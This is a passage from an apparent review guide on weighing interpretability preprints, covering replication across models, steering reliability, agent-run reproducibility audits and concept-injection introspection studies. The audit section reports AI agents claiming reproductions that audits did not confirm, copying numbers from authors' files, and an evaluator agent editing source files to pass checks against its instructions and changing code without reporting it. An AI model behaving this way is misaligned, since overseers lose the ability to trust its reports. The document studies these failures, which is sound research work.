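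They tried the removal check on h₃, which does carry the toy network's signal, and found that it kept only 20% of its effect. The figure is that low because the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), was left at less than half its original length. When the vector is rescaled to length 1, as the swapping formula requires, it keeps the whole effect. But the misleading direction then passes too, because this network has a single output and the connected part of any direction is a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The check therefore doesn't separate good directions from bad ones in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues had themselves said that the distinction was artificial there.

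Wu and colleagues also report that the MLP swap changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they count as a failure to find anything. This seems too dismissive. The model normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that preference (measured in log-odds) would still leave it at about 6 to 1. Swapping several components together could have changed the answer.

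Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, so the direction could have just learned to return the other answer. The GPT-2 experiment avoids this problem by testing on new names and sentence templates.

The two sides largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues' own search changed 70% of answers when applied to the main activation after layer 8, and 4% when applied to the MLP. Makelov and colleagues establish that a successful swap doesn't locate a feature. A disconnected part doesn't by itself disprove one either, as Wu and colleagues establish. When a preprint reports a swap along one direction, a reader should check whether it also reports a swap of the whole component. If only the single direction has an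 effect, the preprint hasn't shown that the component normally carries the information.

### When several explanations pass

Even a good causal test can support more than one explanation of a behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "overdetermination" for networks in which several mechanisms are each enough to produce the same behaviour. Removing one mechanism may change nothing, and researchers who find one may wrongly conclude that it is the only one.

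In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. You can calculate XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the two methods need different intermediate steps.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. Tests of two possible algorithms, done by swapping internal values, found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but didn't generally leave just one. Large language models may behave differently, but it isn't safe to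 assume that the ambiguity disappears with size.

A match between a network and an algorithm is weaker evidence when the method used to find it is more flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if researchers may translate between them in arbitrarily complicated ways. Without limits on the translation, even a perfect match is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. Preprints should therefore report what kinds of translation were allowed and which other algorithms were tried.

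Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need to choose between several explanations that work. A claim about the mechanism needs an intervention for which the competing explanations predict different results, like the swap that distinguished a sum of 3 from a sum of 15.

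## Does the finding hold in other models?

Most of the causal results in the previous section come from one or two models. Testing a finding in another model helps show whether it depended on some peculiarity of the first. The test can only rule out explanations based on properties that differ between the two models.

The smallest change is to retrain the model with a new random seed, which alters the starting weights and often the order of the training text. A finding that disappears with a new seed was a fluke of one training run. Testing a model of another size from the same family, such as Llama 70B in place of Llama 8B, shows whether the finding depends on scale. Moving to another family, say from Llama to Qwen, changes the architecture, the text and the training recipe together, so success is more convincing than with a new seed, but failure is harder to explain. Researchers can also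 change the training data or objective on purpose, as Karkada and colleagues did when they deleted all co-occurrences between months and still found the circle.

A preprint also has to specify what should recur in other models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tracked attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other positions, in nine seeds of each of four small Pythia models. It focused on heads that mostly attend to the previous token. These heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in every run, but their location varied. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. So a claim that these heads form in layer 3 might not hold for a new seed, even though a claim about when they appear would.

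### Four models can be fewer than four checks

Suppose a preprint finds the same emotion ring in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. These models learned from overlapping collections of web text, so their results aren't independent. If n results each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, then

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose the results from n models each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. If the results were independent, their mean would have variance σ²/n. With the correlation, the mean is only as precise as the mean of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. For four models, that is 1.6 results when ρ is 0.5 and about 1.2 when ρ is 0.8. Adding more models can never raise this number above 1/ρ.

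Studies of models' answers suggest that their errors can be highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Its possible explanations include overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures. Some answers may have leaked into the training data, which could affect the figures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of models and 60% in another. Both rates were about twice the baseline or more. Accurate models agreed more than weak ones.

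Majority voting shows the practical effect of these correlations. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models got the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. None of these studies measured activations, so their correlations can't be used in the formula for a claim about geometry, but they are a reason not to count results from four models as four independent confirmations.

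Some pairs of models barely count as separate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Llama model that can read images and the text-only Llama it resembles gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A preprint that tests a base model, its chat version and a fine-tuned copy has tested only one model family.

Agreement between model families trained on shared text supports the claim that models trained on web text develop a ring of emotions, because the text is part of that explanation. It is weaker support for the claim that any capable system would develop the ring, since the four models may agree only because people write about emotions in the same ways. Claims of convergence across models have the same problem. One check that takes little compute is to look for the ring in word2vec embeddings. If it appears there, finding it in a fifth large model adds little evidence.

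### What recurs across seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 medium models that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in seed, the conditions most favourable to recurrence. They ran 100 million tokens through each model. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it most strongly. The best of many thousands of candidates will correlate somewhat by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer.

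Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or 1.3%, beat this baseline by more than 0.5 on average. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are nearly the same size. The researchers acknowledge that the cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, so the exact percentages matter less than how low they are. The few recurring neurons seem important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse, and that over 80% of them stayed universal at later stages of training.

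This result counts against a preprint about "the deception neuron", but not necessarily against one about geometry. Rotating every vector in the toy model by 45 degrees would leave all the lengths and angles unchanged, but each new number would mix both old ones. Two models can therefore share a geometry even if few of their neurons match.

Larger patterns are more stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Probes for grammar, sentiment and topic gave similar results across seeds. Agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, so someone who studied a single run at that size would have had a one-in-five chance of picking an unusual model. Both outliers had sudden spikes in their training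 loss.

A map of a model's internal organisation can also keep the same general shape across training runs while its details vary. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), the overall shape was much the same across four seeds, but one part, the "spacing fin", developed differently in two of them.

### Different SAEs, different features

When the measuring tool is an SAE, its random seed matters too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Each SAE learned 32,768 features. They matched the two sets of features one-to-one to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the vectors that detect each feature and once using the vectors that write it back. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave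 it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Larger SAEs, with 131,000 features and trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The 0.7 threshold is strict, since the best match among 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15 in a model this wide. But most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly different, so a slightly lower threshold wouldn't change these percentages much. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

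Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to something unrelated, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. So a convincing label isn't evidence that another SAE would find the same feature.

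Training the SAEs for longer increased the overlap, and adding features reduced it. Older ReLU designs were more stable than the newer TopK ones, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features recurred. Paulo and Belrose also suggest that SAEs may break up curved structures in different ways. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows such splitting in Mistral-7B, where 12 features contribute most to the ring of months. A flat ring probably can't explain the unshared features, though, because twelve evenly spaced directions around a circle are 30 degrees apart. Another such set on the same circle would have a close match for each of them, at most 15 degrees away.

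Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. A preprint that bases a claim on one named feature should report whether SAEs trained with other seeds also find it. Training more SAEs takes much less compute than training another language model.

### How reliable are steering vectors?

Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) examined individual inputs for 40 behaviours in Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For several behaviours, the steering vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. Its success often depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though the training examples used both labels equally often.

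Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues inferred that steerability mostly depends on the dataset. Their inference is reasonable, but both models were tested on the same questions, so any defect in the questions affected both.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B, with seven ways of writing the training prompts. The steering vectors from all seven had a positive effect on average, but steering moved about a third of inputs the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% for the best behaviour to 50% for the worst. Steering worked better when the differences between the activations for wanted and unwanted answers pointed in similar directions.

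Those results came from one model, and the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) listed tests in more models as future work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Agreement among the differences correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82. The distance between the two groups of activations, relative to their spread, predicted steerability about as well. This conflicts with *What Can We Actually Steer?*, which found no useful relationship between separation and success. Bhattarai and Alhanai used only multiple-choice questions, so their result may not hold for free text.

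The widest survey studied other methods. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families on 11 tasks, such as naming a country's capital. A function vector adds up the typical outputs of a few attention heads while the model reads examples of a task. A task vector replaces an activation with one from a prompt containing examples. Either should let the model do the task without seeing examples, so the researchers compared its accuracy with what the model achieved given five examples. The table gives the share of model-task pairs that reached each level:

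| Method | At least half of five-example accuracy | At least 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, usual settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings for each pair | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer for each pair | 69% | 35% |

Even with the best settings, function vectors reached less than half the target in about a quarter of cases. The figures in the last two rows are biased upward because they are the highest scores from a search.

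Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, a method that tries to make answers more factual by comparing a model's final prediction with one from an earlier layer. Its inventors had reported results only for the first Llama family. On a truthfulness test, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32%. It improved one of nine other models, left five the same and made three worse.

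Readers can rely on the claim that steering vectors shift average answers in the models tested. A claim that steering controls a behaviour needs results for individual inputs, in the model where someone plans to use steering. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found that in Llama, the right task's vector had an effect of 0.82, while none of four other vectors of equal length exceeded 0.09. The second model did not show the same specificity.

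### Averages can hide a reversal

If a vector shifts behaviour by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in three models and by −0.3 in a fourth, the average shift is 0.3. An abstract could accurately report a positive average effect even though a developer who applied the vector to the fourth model would make its behaviour worse. Averages can hide the same problem in introspection results, some of which reverse between models.

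Averaging over datasets carries the same risk. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured the intrinsic dimension of the activation differences, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary. Across all 38 datasets, intrinsic dimension had a weak positive correlation with steerability in every model, between 0.16 and 0.39. The correlation was positive for the truthfulness and safety datasets but negative for the 26 datasets about personality and opinions. Preprints should report results for each model and dataset separately, including failures.

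### One careful study or ten quick ones?

Testing a finding in more models reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a flaw that all the tests share. For example, if a sentiment probe succeeds by detecting the word "awful", it will succeed in every model that processes English, and the agreement between models will make the mistake look like a general rule.

A careful study of one model can rule out explanations that a survey would leave open. Feucht and colleagues learned more about calendar arithmetic from their swaps in Llama-3.1-8B than they would have from plotting the circle of months in ten models. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, an automated evaluator sometimes tested generalisation by checking only whether early layers played a similar role in a second model, which the human experts considered insufficient. Trott acknowledges a similar limit in his survey, which measured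 where the heads attend but didn't test what they do.

Some readers don't need a general claim. For example, a team that wants to monitor one deployed model needs the finding to hold in that model, so a thorough study of that model is more useful to them than a survey that omits it.

### What to ask of a preprint

The number and kind of models a preprint needs depend on its claim:

| Claim | What to ask for |
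|---|---|
| This structure exists in a model | One model, with the baselines and interventions from earlier sections |
| This SAE feature isn't an accident of training the SAE | SAEs with several seeds |
| This training recipe produces the structure | Several seeds of the language model |
| The structure gets stronger with size | Several sizes from one family, with more than one seed at each if possible |
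| Language models do this | Several families, reported separately |
| The structure doesn't depend on human text | Models trained on different data |

Finding a property in several model families is still only weak evidence that language models in general have it. If 47% of families had the property, four chosen at random would all have it about 5% of the time, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. Four successes out of four are compatible with a property that half of all families lack. Researchers also don't choose families at random. Trott points out that the available models exist because of particular commercial and research interests, so they aren't a representative sample of possible models.

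For most models, the public can't get extra seeds either. Pythia is an exception, but its extra seeds stop at 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that trained ten seeds of a 7-billion-parameter model but hadn't released the intermediate checkpoints. It would be unfair to set aside a preprint for lacking seeds that only a large company could produce. Its authors can still limit their claim to the run they studied.

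Findings are harder to check in closed models because outsiders can't read or change the activations, which is why Da Silva and colleagues had to leave these models out. When a company reports a structure inside its own closed model, outsiders can look for it in open models, but failing to find it there wouldn't refute the claim. They can also test any predictions about the closed model's outputs that follow from the claim. Until the company lets someone else examine the activations, the claim about the structure itself deserves a "note", however good the company's reputation.

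## What does a replication record show?

Teams use the word "replication" for work that removes different doubts, so a reader needs to find out what each team did. One team may have rerun the authors' script, while another tested the authors' interpretation against a different one.

| What other people do | Doubt it removes | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the authors' code | The code doesn't produce the reported numbers | The code contains a mistake |
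| Write new code from the paper's text | The result comes from a bug or an unreported choice | The result is peculiar to the data or model |
| Repeat the study on new data or another model | The result is peculiar to the first data or model | The result doesn't mean what the authors think |
| Test a rival explanation | That rival accounts for the result | Some other rival does |

Rerunning a study's code repeats every mistake in it. *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021) describes studies that randomly split data from different periods, which let a model train on later events and then "predict" earlier ones. Rerunning their code would produce the same inflated scores.

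Reproducing a result with new code is a harder test. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* points out that a bug in the original code may have improved the results. If nobody can get the result without that code, another possible reason is that the paper didn't explain what made the method work. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a large effort of this kind by Raff, which reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers (64%).

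*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), an interpretability paper, combines several kinds of test. It repeated a study of how language models handle a prompt that contradicts a fact they have learned, then tried a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. It also changed the prompts, because the original ones repeated a whole sentence and the model might have been reacting to the repetition.

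A finding can hold up under reruns, new code and new data even if the paper's interpretation of it is wrong. The word-analogy result could have passed all three tests because the standard procedure included the rule excluding the input words. Working code still makes rival explanations easier to test, as it did for the critics of Park and colleagues.

### An agent checks 30 interpretability projects

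Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator that covers reruns and new data but not rival explanations. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It checked 30 projects. Ten were AI agents' attempts to repeat published findings, and ten were agents' answers to open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories for papers by human researchers, including the study of universal neurons in GPT-2.

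MechEvalAgent applies yes-or-no checks under three headings. Coherence covers whether the conclusions match the results and whether the code does what the plan describes. Reproducibility covers whether the code runs and whether a new run gives the same results to within 5%. The agent doing the new run can't see the original report, so it can't copy the conclusions. Generalisability covers whether the finding holds in a new model or on new data, but a single successful example is enough to pass.

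Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found, and it reported 51 others that they had not found.

Some of these problems would have misled a reader. One agent-written project reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples, and the full data gave 0.72. Another concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis about a circuit (a small set of components thought to perform a task), although the circuit's score was −4.2% of the full model's. One human-written repository, for a paper on erasing concepts from models, lacked the code for its probes and its tests against attacks. The experts also caught problems that MechEvalAgent missed, including a figure that should have been an average over a whole task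 but came from translation alone.

The 90% figure sounds worse than it is. MechEvalAgent ran three times on each project, and a project failed a check if any of the three runs marked it "fail". There were about ten reproducibility checks, and human-written projects passed 78.9% of all checks. A project with an independent 79% chance of passing each of ten checks would pass all ten only 9% of the time (0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.09). So most projects could fail at least one check while passing most of them. Many failures came from missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape. One check penalised repeated code, and the human experts agreed with MechEvalAgent's verdicts on it only 30–40% of the time.

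Agent-written projects passed about 75% of the checks, and human-written ones did only slightly better overall. The gap was much wider on statistics, where six of the ten human-written projects gave suitable error bars or significance tests for their main results and none of the agent-written ones did.

The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them judged each project. They rated MechEvalAgent's findings above 4.7 out of 5, which gives the 51 extra problems some support, but they had built the tool themselves. The list of checks is a larger limit, because a sentiment probe that only detects the word "awful" could pass all of them.

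### Starting from the claim alone

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) took 16 recent interpretability papers, on topics including emotion, belief and safety, and gave AI systems only the claim to test from each. The systems had no access to the paper or its code, so they had to design their own experiments. If a different experiment reaches the same finding, the finding probably doesn't depend on the original method. Rerunning the original experiment can't establish this.

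Three human experts scored each attempt. The researchers' own system, also called Mechanist, averaged 87% for its use of data, 83% for experimental design, 92% for execution and 86% for analysis. Claude Code scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower.

These percentages measure how well the systems worked, not the share of claims that held up. The experts checked, for example, whether a system had kept its training and test data apart and whether it had intervened on the model before making a causal claim. A system could score well without confirming the original paper's claim, because it could earn credit for plausibly explaining why its result differed.

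The comparison is more useful as a warning about failed replications. In one steering experiment, Claude Code replaced the specified method with another and didn't tune the steering strength, so a negative result would have been evidence about a method the original paper hadn't used. Mechanist's scores also varied by topic, averaging 90.3% on papers about models that handle images as well as text but 67.4% on safety papers, which alignment researchers would most want to check.

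### What a check costs

Human experts in Bai and colleagues' study needed 3.35 hours on average for a human-written repository, and MechEvalAgent took about an hour. Salunkhe and colleagues had four AI agents each try to reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, at an average cost of $12.21 per attempt and $66 per confirmed success.

Reproducing an entire paper can cost far more. SAI, a company that reviews research with AI agents, audited all 168 papers selected for talks at ICML 2026. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press report, says SAI estimated that a full rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper and over $100,000 for 17 of 105 papers.

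The gap comes largely from how much each group tried to rerun. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues chose the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the central claim, and anyone doing triage can do the same. Representation-geometry preprints often take few resources to check, because the main result may need only the activations of an open model on a few thousand sentences. Shared software also helps. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework for running interpretability experiments and uses it to reproduce two established studies. Authors can save checkers time by listing which script produces each figure. An audit described in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) used such lists to guide its agents, because finding the right code in a large repository can be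 difficult.

### How far to trust an agent's verdict

Cheap replication attempts often fail. In Salunkhe and colleagues' study, the best agent reproduced 41% of papers when authors had released code, data and trained weights. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% when it also had to write the code. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and stronger agents would probably do better. Most failed attempts also stopped early, after using an average of 29% of their computing budget.

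An agent's success should therefore change a reader's mind more than its failure. Suppose a reader gives a paper's main number a 70% chance of being right, and the agent reproduces 40% of right numbers and 5% of wrong ones:

after a success: 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95
after a failure: 0.7 × 0.6 / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.60

This assumes that someone has confirmed the success, which matters because agents often misreport their own results. In the same study, agents claimed 128 reproductions, but an audit of their logs and outputs confirmed only 73. One agent claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while another claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. In nine attempts, the agent had just repeated a number that came with the authors' files.

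MechEvalAgent had similar faults when it checked projects. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. When told to copy and rerun code exactly, it occasionally ran only some of the functions or changed the copy without reporting it. Bai and colleagues also found that it tended to avoid negative feedback. They restricted its access to files and had a separate agent verify its reruns.

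Agents are more dependable when they point to a specific discrepancy that a person can look up. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare papers with their code and cite the exact place in each where the two disagreed. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in 87 papers. Machine-learning researchers examined 120 of the discrepancies and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. This false-alarm rate is low, but it doesn't show how many problems the agent missed.

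A reader who sends an agent to check a preprint should ask for the commands, logs and raw outputs along with the verdict, and should hide the expected number from the agent where possible. If the agent has to write its own code, it should first reproduce a smaller figure from the paper. Successful agents in Salunkhe and colleagues' study did this before using much computing time, and skipping it was the most common mistake among unsuccessful ones.

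### How to read a record

The number of replications matters less than what each one tested. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, invited people to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results, and some claims to have falsified a paper were themselves wrong. Some entries tested nothing relevant. For example, JIghomena's *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* concerns a paper about processing long texts in segments, but its experiment consisted of giving ten maths problems to an unrelated model.

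A report that a paper failed to replicate needs the same scrutiny. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, writes that 58 of 92 ICML papers in SAI's audit could not be reproduced, meaning that SAI's agents had not reproduced more than 40% of their claims. 机器之心 adds that the median paper's score was 28–30%, and that it rose to 42–50% when SAI left out experiments that its agents hadn't run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for. A good part of the shortfall was therefore missing evidence. SAI also has a commercial interest in finding problems, and its co-founder Chenhao Tan co-wrote the MechEvalAgent study, so the two audits aren't fully independent evidence in favor of using agents to check papers.

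Readers should also ask whether they would have heard about failures. Suppose ten teams test a false claim, each with a 5% chance of a positive result by luck. The chance that at least one gets a positive result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If one team succeeds and the others don't publish, the record consists of one success. *Position* (2025) argues that machine-learning conferences should have a track for refutations and critiques, and notes that reputable researchers have publicly contested several top papers, including an ICML 2022 prize-winner. Failures now have more outlets. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces an official reproducibility track that accepts failed and partial replications, and Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) offered a $500 award for the best negative result. A record without failures is therefore weaker evidence if it dates from before 2026.

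How authors responded to criticism is often the most informative part of the record. Park and colleagues added new baselines when critics challenged their polytope results, and those baselines now let a reader tell which of their claims to keep. Tests of models' introspection have also narrowed the original claims. Preprint servers usually keep old versions, so a reader can compare the abstracts to see whether a claim has become narrower, though later papers may still cite the broader one.

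Citation counts add very little evidence that a finding replicates. Researchers may cite a finding to build on it, dispute it or fill out a list of examples, without ever running the code, and all of these citations count equally. It is more useful to search the citing papers for "replicate" or "reproduce" and open the ones that report an experiment.

### When nobody has tried

Many preprints have no replication record. A missing record counts against a claim only if a successful replication would probably have appeared by now, and in its favour only if a failed one would have. Neither is likely for a month-old preprint by an unknown author, so the reader should judge the claim on the paper's own evidence. If a well-known finding has had public code for years, many people have probably run the code, and some of those who got stuck will have complained, often on the repository's issues page,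 which takes a few minutes to read. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses such pages as a record of where attempts to reproduce papers ran into trouble.

Missing code alone shouldn't put a preprint in "set aside". SAI audited 168 of the most highly rated ICML papers, and only 104 had public code. But without code, a reader has to trust the numbers or rebuild the analysis.

When a preprint has code available but no recorded replication attempts, the best response is usually to reproduce the main figure, then rerun it with one change, such as shuffled labels or random model weights. Once the code works, the extra run takes little effort, and it tests a rival explanation that a plain rerun would not. Someone who only wants to mention the finding can skip this and write "note". A team that plans to build a monitor on the finding should do the rerun first, however strong the paper looks.

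## How should claims about introspection and consciousness be read?

A preprint finds a direction in a model's activations that separates sentences claiming experience from sentences denying it, and concludes that the model may be conscious. The route from that measurement to that conclusion passes through several claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What might be true instead |
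|---|---|---|
| The model represents the concept of experience | A probe separates texts about experience from other texts, and beats the usual baselines | The probe reads particular words or a style of writing |
| The concept shapes what the model says about itself | Steering along the direction changes its self-descriptions, and random directions don't | The vector changes its answers to everything |
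| Its self-reports track its internal states | Changing a state changes the report to match, when the text gives no clue | The report responds to any disturbance |
| It has experiences | A theory of which states are conscious, and evidence that the model has such states | The theory is wrong |

A model can represent experience without having any, just as it can represent volcanoes without containing one. Accurate self-reports don't establish experience either. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal state passes a threshold. The reports would be accurate and caused by the internal state, but few people would conclude that the rule feels anything.

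Inferring experience from a system's reports requires a theory of consciousness, and theories differ on what counts as evidence, so the same experiment can be important to one reader and irrelevant to another. According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state, so evidence of such self-representation in a language model would matter a great deal. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical causal structure of the hardware, so the software's reports would not settle whether the system is conscious.

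### Can a model know something about itself that others can't?

Asking a model about its inner life is a poor test, because it learned from text in which people describe theirs. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) looked instead for knowledge that comes from a model's internal states and not from its training data. They fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did.

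This suggests that the first model had some access that the second lacked, but the first model may not have inspected its internal states. It could predict whether it would choose a short-term option by working out its answer and reporting that. Singh and colleagues count this as privileged access but not as monitoring of internal states. By privileged access, they mean that the report depends on more than the input reveals.

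*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), which tested models without fine-tuning, reached the opposite result. It compared models' stated judgements about language with the probabilities they assigned to sentences. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements about matters such as grammar matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. The survey calls the overall evidence for privileged access "mixed".

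### Injecting a concept into Claude

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, used steering to create internal states with known content. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words. In a new prompt, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector while Claude processed the question and wrote its answer.

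A trial counted as a success only if Claude named the right concept and reported a thought before using the word for it. The order matters because a model steered towards bread may start talking about bread, and could then infer the injection from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Choosing the best result from a search over layers and strengths inflates the 20% somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap between the two rates.

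Lindsey also injected the vectors before unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Claude didn't say yes more often. Random vectors had to be about four times as long to have any effect, and even then they produced reports on only 9 of 100 trials. However, the explanation in the prompt mattered. When the question was just "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested Claude had noticed the concept.

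Claude sometimes described the injected thoughts in emotional terms. Lindsey makes no claim about subjective experience and points out that the experiment can't verify those descriptions. The study also gives only indirect evidence that Claude represents its own state rather than just reacting to it.

### Replications in open models

Other teams repeated the experiment on open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection on 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent trials, and Llama on 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so their true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

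Both models were much worse at naming the concept, with at most 14% of trials correct at any layer. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On their account, the models sometimes name the right concept because the injected vector makes that word more likely, as steering usually does.

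They tested this by replacing the model's previous reply, "Ok.", with the concept word, such as "Bread." In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. If naming and detection can change independently, Lindsey's 20% success rate, which counts only trials where the model did both, may combine a real detection signal with an ordinary steering effect.

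*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the test on Gemma 3 27B and again found moderate detection without false alarms across several prompt wordings. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not a fully independent replication. The paper also traced the ability to post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, accurate detection first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

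### A shift towards "yes"

An injection might simply make a model more likely to answer yes. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", it appeared to detect strong early injections with 97.3% accuracy. But the same injections shifted its answers just as far towards yes on questions like "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

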